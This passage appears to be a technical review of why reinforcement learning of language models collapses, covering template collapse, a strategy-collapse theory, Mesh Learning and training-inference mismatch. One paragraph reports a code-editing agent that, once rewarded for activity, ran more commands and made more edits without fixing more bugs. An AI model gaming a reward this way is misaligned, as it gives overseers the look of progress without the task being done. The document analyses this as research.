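Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a spike in the probability of these tokens. Their counts show that the tokens became dominant, but not why GRPO made them more likely. An empty call completes no task, so it shouldn't receive a higher reward than a failed attempt.

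### A code-editing agent that stopped writing

Verma reports an even faster collapse in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix real software bugs. The agent ran commands in a sealed environment and earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

Regularization can't be the cause in this run, which had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Verma blames the scarcity of successes, which left nearly every group with identical rewards, and suggests that the model settled on a short, safe output. But under GRPO, a group in which every rollout fails produces no update. The push toward four-token outputs must have come from the few groups with mixed rewards or from a fault elsewhere in the training setup. With one run and no record of which rollouts earned rewards, we can't tell which.

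Verma then changed the setup over five more runs. Clip-Cov and a KL penalty prevented collapse in the second run, but a later run collapsed after about 20 steps. The last run was stable for 146 steps but didn't improve. Its average reward went from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. By then the reward also gave credit for activity such as running commands and producing edits, and the agent learned to do more of both without fixing more bugs.

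### Lost ability and hidden ability

A model can score zero because it has lost an ability or only because its output is no longer in a usable form. To find out which, Hao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a second benchmark, once with the call format used in training and once with a different one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Original benchmark | Second benchmark, same format | Second benchmark, different format |
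|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on correct solutions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on written critiques | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

After GRPO, the model failed completely in the format it had trained on but did almost as well as before in the other format, so it had kept its ability to make single tool calls. The test can't show whether it also kept its ability to do tasks that take several turns, because it scored zero on those in the other format both before and after training. The remedies in the last two rows raised scores on the original benchmark but more than halved them in the other format, so a successful run can also make an ability depend on one format.

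There is much less evidence for the code-editing agent. A policy that writes four tokens can't fix a bug, but Verma didn't test whether a different prompt would restore normal output. The model could rarely fix these bugs to begin with, so it had little of that ability to lose.

Template collapse eventually lowers the agent's task success. It is unknown whether the agent could still reason about its particular task. Zhou and Li found that a Countdown model could finish many solutions it no longer started on its own, once they supplied the opening. A similar test could give a collapsed agent the first words of a plan that fits its task, to see whether it can finish the plan.

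## Sudden loss of accuracy late in training

Accuracy can also collapse in single-turn training with correct rewards, often after a long period of improvement. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that accuracy on the 2026 AIME crashed suddenly under five training recipes, in models from the Qwen and Phi families. The recipes were GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (a variant that clips the probability ratio of a whole rollout instead of each token), and two versions of GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. One version used the usual KL penalty, and the other used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

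They propose that accuracy crashes because training removes strategies until too few remain to support accurate answers, which they call catastrophic strategy collapse. But in the Countdown experiments, accuracy rose while solutions disappeared, so they need to explain why losing strategies would instead make accuracy crash.

### Grouping rollouts by their gradients

Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how rollouts respond to training, without looking at the text. They compare rollouts for the same problem by the dot product of their gradients, which Nguyen and colleagues used to measure interference between problems.

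Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if their inner product is positive and they have nearly the same inner products with every rollout in the sample. "Nearly" means within a fraction ε of the largest inner product, and ε was 0.05 in the paper's test. (The full definition also requires the two rollouts to have the same neighbours, so that the groups don't overlap.) Suppose three rollouts have the gradients (1, 0.04), (1, 0) and (0, 1):

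| Inner product with | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Rollout 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rollout 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows differ by at most 0.04, so rollouts 1 and 2 form one strategy and rollout 3 forms another. Rewarding rollout 1 also makes rollout 2 more likely, but has almost no effect on rollout 3.

To check whether these groups correspond to recognizable methods, Huang and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to sort correct MATH-500 solutions by method. Pairs that used the same method had much more positive inner products than pairs that used different ones, so gradients reflect the method to some extent. But the limit of 0.05 is strict. If two rollouts have the longest gradients in the sample, their cosine similarity must be at least 0.95. Two solutions that use the same method in different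 words could fail this test, so there may be many more strategies in this sense than methods.

### The argument that accuracy must fall

The argument combines a concentration theorem with a lower bound on the number of strategies. The theorem works as follows:

1. Each update changes a strategy's probability in proportion to its current probability and its fitness. Fitness measures how strongly the updates from all training problems push the strategy up or down.
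2. Two strategies almost never have exactly the same fitness, so one gains on the others.
3. With high probability, one strategy soon holds nearly all the probability for a given question. This takes far fewer steps than a rollout has tokens, and the strategy then stays dominant for a number of steps up to one divided by the learning rate, or a million in the paper's runs.

The lower bound concerns how many strategies an accurate model needs. Let N be the number of test questions, P the accuracy, and m the smallest number of strategies that any question had before training. Let γ be the chance that a strategy for one question can produce the correct answer to another. Then

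number of strategies ≥ c · m · N^(P − γ)

where c is a constant that depends on how evenly the starting model spread its probability. The reasoning is that if every question has a different answer, a correct answer identifies its question. The strategies of an accurate model therefore carry a lot of information about the questions, which takes many strategies. Since training leaves one strategy per question and accuracy requires more, Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy must eventually fall.

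### Why one strategy per question can be enough

The bound counts strategies over the whole test set, so a policy can satisfy it with only one strategy per question. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 80%, four equally likely strategies per question at the start, and γ = 0, the constant c is 0.32 and the bound requires at least 0.32 × 4 × 500^0.8, or about 185 strategies. A fully collapsed policy with one strategy per question has 500. It would violate the bound only if its accuracy were above 96%.

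To derive the factor m, Huang and colleagues also assume that the mix of strategies has hardly moved from where it started. This contradicts the concentration theorem, whatever happens to accuracy. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and rollouts of 8,000 tokens, they estimate a KL divergence on the order of 0.00006. But going from four equally likely strategies to one gives a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39, and according to the concentration theorem, this change happens in the same period of training. Without the assumption, the bound drops to about half of N^(P − γ), and using one strategy per question always satisfies it.

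Huang and colleagues tested the bound on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them satisfied it. This is weak evidence, because the bound holds only up to a constant and is easy for a model to exceed. A better test would be whether models fall below the bound as they suddenly lose accuracy.

GPQA, a set of science questions with four answer options, is an acknowledged exception. Any strategy can produce the letter that answers some other question, so γ is close to 1 and the bound requires almost nothing. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't fill the gap in the argument for the other benchmarks.

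The theory also doesn't explain why accuracy falls suddenly. The surviving strategy is the one that training favours most, so a policy that always uses it should do well on the training problems. Accuracy on other problems might fall, but on the mathematics benchmarks that loss was gradual and affected pass@k, while first-try accuracy kept rising.

One of the paper's examples suggests a different kind of failure, in which the model still has a working strategy but makes a mistake in the last step. The problem asks for the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, …, and the correct answer is 243/625. A collapsed model found the ratio, chose the right formula and correctly reached 273,375/703,125, but then incorrectly simplified this fraction to 9/25. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but counting them before and after a crash would be a useful check.

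### Why a fixed KL penalty can fail

Two of the recipes crashed even though they had a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Huang and colleagues explain this by applying the formula for the penalized optimum from the first section to strategies instead of outputs. If the best strategy earns at least Δ more reward than any other, its odds at the optimum are at least exp(Δ/β) times its starting odds. If it starts at 25% probability, it reaches 99% once Δ/β is 5.7, so with β = 0.001 a reward gap of 0.0057 is enough. Under the JS penalty, a gap of 69β is always enough, which is 0.069 here.

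Equally rewarded strategies keep their starting ratio at this optimum, so the theorem doesn't show that the penalty must fail. When one strategy really does earn more, concentrating on it raises the expected reward, so this result doesn't explain a sudden loss of accuracy either.

### A warning index

Computing gradients for every rollout takes too much memory, so Huang and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, v, which is much smaller. Their Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) for a group of G rollouts is

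MEI = |v₁ + … + v_G|² / ( |v₁|² + … + |v_G|² )

The index is about 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal value, which was estimated from three datasets and two models before training. In the reported runs, the index crossed the threshold early in training and surged again before accuracy collapsed.

The threshold is very sensitive. With 16 rollouts whose gradients have equal length, an index of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0009, while complete agreement would give an index of 16. Crossing the threshold shows that the rollouts have become slightly more alike than before training, which could happen in many healthy runs. The later surge seems more informative. To judge how well the index works as a warning, one would need to know how often it crosses the threshold in runs that never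 crash.

### Balancing the strategies

Mesh Learning is the proposed remedy. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem, without any calculations. During training, the policy writes a separate set of rollouts for each description. At test time, the policy gets no descriptions and has to propose a method itself.

The second part is a penalty that keeps the four strategies growing at similar rates. The trainer measures how much the average log-probability of each strategy's correct rollouts has risen since the start, then converts the four increases into shares with a softmax. For example, increases of 2, 1, 1 and 0 nats give shares of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The penalty pushes each strategy down or up in proportion to the difference between its share and 0.25, so in this example it holds back the first strategy and helps the fourth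 the most. It has no effect when all four rise equally.

| Qwen3-4B accuracy (%) | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 21.6 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with method descriptions | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 37.8 |
| Best of the five recipes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 84.3 | 45.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

Mesh Learning scored highest on every benchmark and avoided the crashes. Its largest gain was 13.4 points on AIME 2026, but that benchmark has only 30 problems and each score averages four samples. The gain is therefore about 16 more correct answers out of 120, which could come from as few as four problems. The pass@128 results, which count a problem as solved if any of 128 tries is correct, are stronger evidence that the method preserves variety. On this measure, Qwen3-4B gained 32.6 points on AIME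 2026, or about ten problems.

Descriptions without the balancing penalty brought little or no improvement, so extra hints about methods can't explain the gains. This control is valuable, but five of GRPO's eight scores across the two Qwen models were identical to one decimal place with and without the descriptions, which is surprising for separate training runs.

The GPQA results also fit the theory poorly. Phi-4-mini-reasoning made its largest gain on GPQA, from 23.0% with DAPO to 34.5%, although a loss of strategies should do no harm on this benchmark. Guessing would score 25%, so the models that scored lower probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions. Some of the gain may come from finishing more answers within the token limit.

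### Two programs with slightly different probabilities

A rival explanation is that the software causes the loss of accuracy. Most RLVR systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute gradients. Both use the same parameters but do the arithmetic in different orders, so rounding can give them different results. For example, BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, can't represent any number between 1 and 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

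The model therefore has two slightly different policies, a problem known as training-inference mismatch. The sampler's policy generates the rollouts, but the trainer updates its own policy as if that policy had generated them, which biases the updates. An improvement in the trainer's policy may also fail to carry over to the sampler's policy, which is the one researchers test.

Huang and colleagues sampled with SGLang and trained with PyTorch's FSDP2, so their runs could have had this problem. The settings they list include no correction for it.

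Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested the effect of numerical precision. FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, but the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.00098, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large as BF16's. The researchers selected 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring accuracy on these problems close to 100%.

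| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% or 84%, depending on the training framework | Collapsed |
| GRPO, corrected for each token | BF16 | 82% or 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, corrected for each rollout | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient, corrected for each rollout | FP16 | About 99% | Stable |

The corrections multiply an update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, and the two GRPO versions cap the ratio or discard rollouts where it is too large. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities grew before the collapse. Some tokens ended up with a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other.

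Changing the format for both programs also makes the gradients more precise, so the table alone can't show that the mismatch was responsible. In a more informative run, Qi and colleagues kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only the sampler in 32-bit precision. Training was fully stable, though sampling took almost three times as long. BF16 training also failed for a model derived from Llama 3.2, after about 150 steps, while the FP16 run continued smoothly.

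### Making the probabilities match exactly

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removes the mismatch. Its sampler, VeXact, does the same calculations in the same order as the trainer, so their probabilities are bit-for-bit identical. The researchers compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used sampler, keeping the rest of the training the same.

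In GRPO training of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. Training with VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and a Llama model.

A larger model trained with a simpler algorithm followed the same pattern. It was a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only some parts of the network. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280, but then its score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact, the score reached 53.4%.

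These comparisons are the best evidence about what causes sudden crashes, because only the sampler changed. They also count against the idea that GRPO itself must eventually destroy accuracy. Huang and colleagues allow for occasional runs that don't collapse, but their account doesn't allow for a change of sampler reliably preventing collapse. But the VeXact experiments didn't measure strategies, so the stable models may still have narrowed to fewer strategies.

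The damage can start before the usual measurements show it. In the GRPO run with vLLM, estimates of the KL divergence between successive policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. In a test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage during the first ten steps, compared with none when using VeXact.

A few tokens may cause most of the harm. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces collapses to sequences in which one or a few tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but as low as 0.01 in the trainer. For the other tokens, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. Some fixes only delayed the failure by a few steps, but filtering out the extreme cases prevented it. Entropy rose sharply in these runs, so the policy was spreading its probability more widely as it failed,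 which is hard to call concentration on one strategy.

### How much mismatch ordinary models have

The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found many extreme differences in such a model. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the differences were small and bounded, as expected from ordinary rounding. Huang and colleagues trained only dense models, which is a reason to doubt that mismatch caused their crashes. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the VeXact experiments and the model in the main FP16 experiment are also dense.

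Yu and colleagues also show that the same disagreement matters more for uncertain tokens. If p is the trainer's probability for a token, and its odds are d times the sampler's, the ratio of the two probabilities is

p + (1 − p) · d

With d = 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1, but only 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. Mismatch therefore distorts updates most where the model is choosing between alternatives, which could include strategies. Nobody seems to have tested whether this distortion contributes to narrowing.

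### Cause or symptom

Mismatch may itself depend on how training is going. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the rate Huang and colleagues used. Validation accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Most corrections delayed the collapse, but only the one that capped the ratio for each token prevented it. Cutting the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low without changing the arithmetic precision.

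Zhang and colleagues conclude that mismatch isn't a fixed amount of rounding noise, and suggest that training moves the parameters into a region where small errors have larger effects. They also report that switching to FP16 was not enough to prevent collapse, which conflicts with Qi and colleagues' results. A smaller learning rate would also slow the concentration of strategies, so the learning-rate experiment doesn't favour either explanation of the crashes.

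One study found that a surge in response length warns of the collapse, and tracking it takes no extra computation. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The study proves that the error in the gradient grows at most with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. Its remedy is to halve the learning rate repeatedly until it reaches a tenth of its starting value, with the interval between halvings set to 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge. This kept training stable for the study's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

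### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to repeat Huang and colleagues' crashing runs with a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. If strategies still disappeared but accuracy held, the mismatch between sampler and trainer would be the cause of the crash, and the loss of strategies would be a separate problem. If accuracy still crashed, the mismatch couldn't be the whole explanation.

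The reverse test would measure mismatch during Mesh Learning. The balancing penalty might prevent crashes by preserving strategies, but it might also keep the policy away from the conditions in which rounding errors grow. If mismatch rose as much as it does under GRPO and accuracy still held, that would strongly support the view that preserving strategies prevents crashes.

Researchers could also test a model that has already crashed. Sampling from it with the trainer's own arithmetic would show whether part of the drop in accuracy exists only in the sampler's version of the policy. They could then give the model the opening of a method it no longer uses, as Zhou and Li did with Countdown. If it finished the solution correctly, that would show it can still carry out the method but no longer starts it on its own. If it made mistakes like the one in the sequence problem whatever method it was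 given, having too few strategies would not be the main problem.

Until someone runs these tests, mismatch is the better-supported cause of sudden crashes, because removing it has prevented crashes in otherwise identical runs. The balancing results are good evidence that preserving strategies improves coverage, but not that losing strategies causes crashes.
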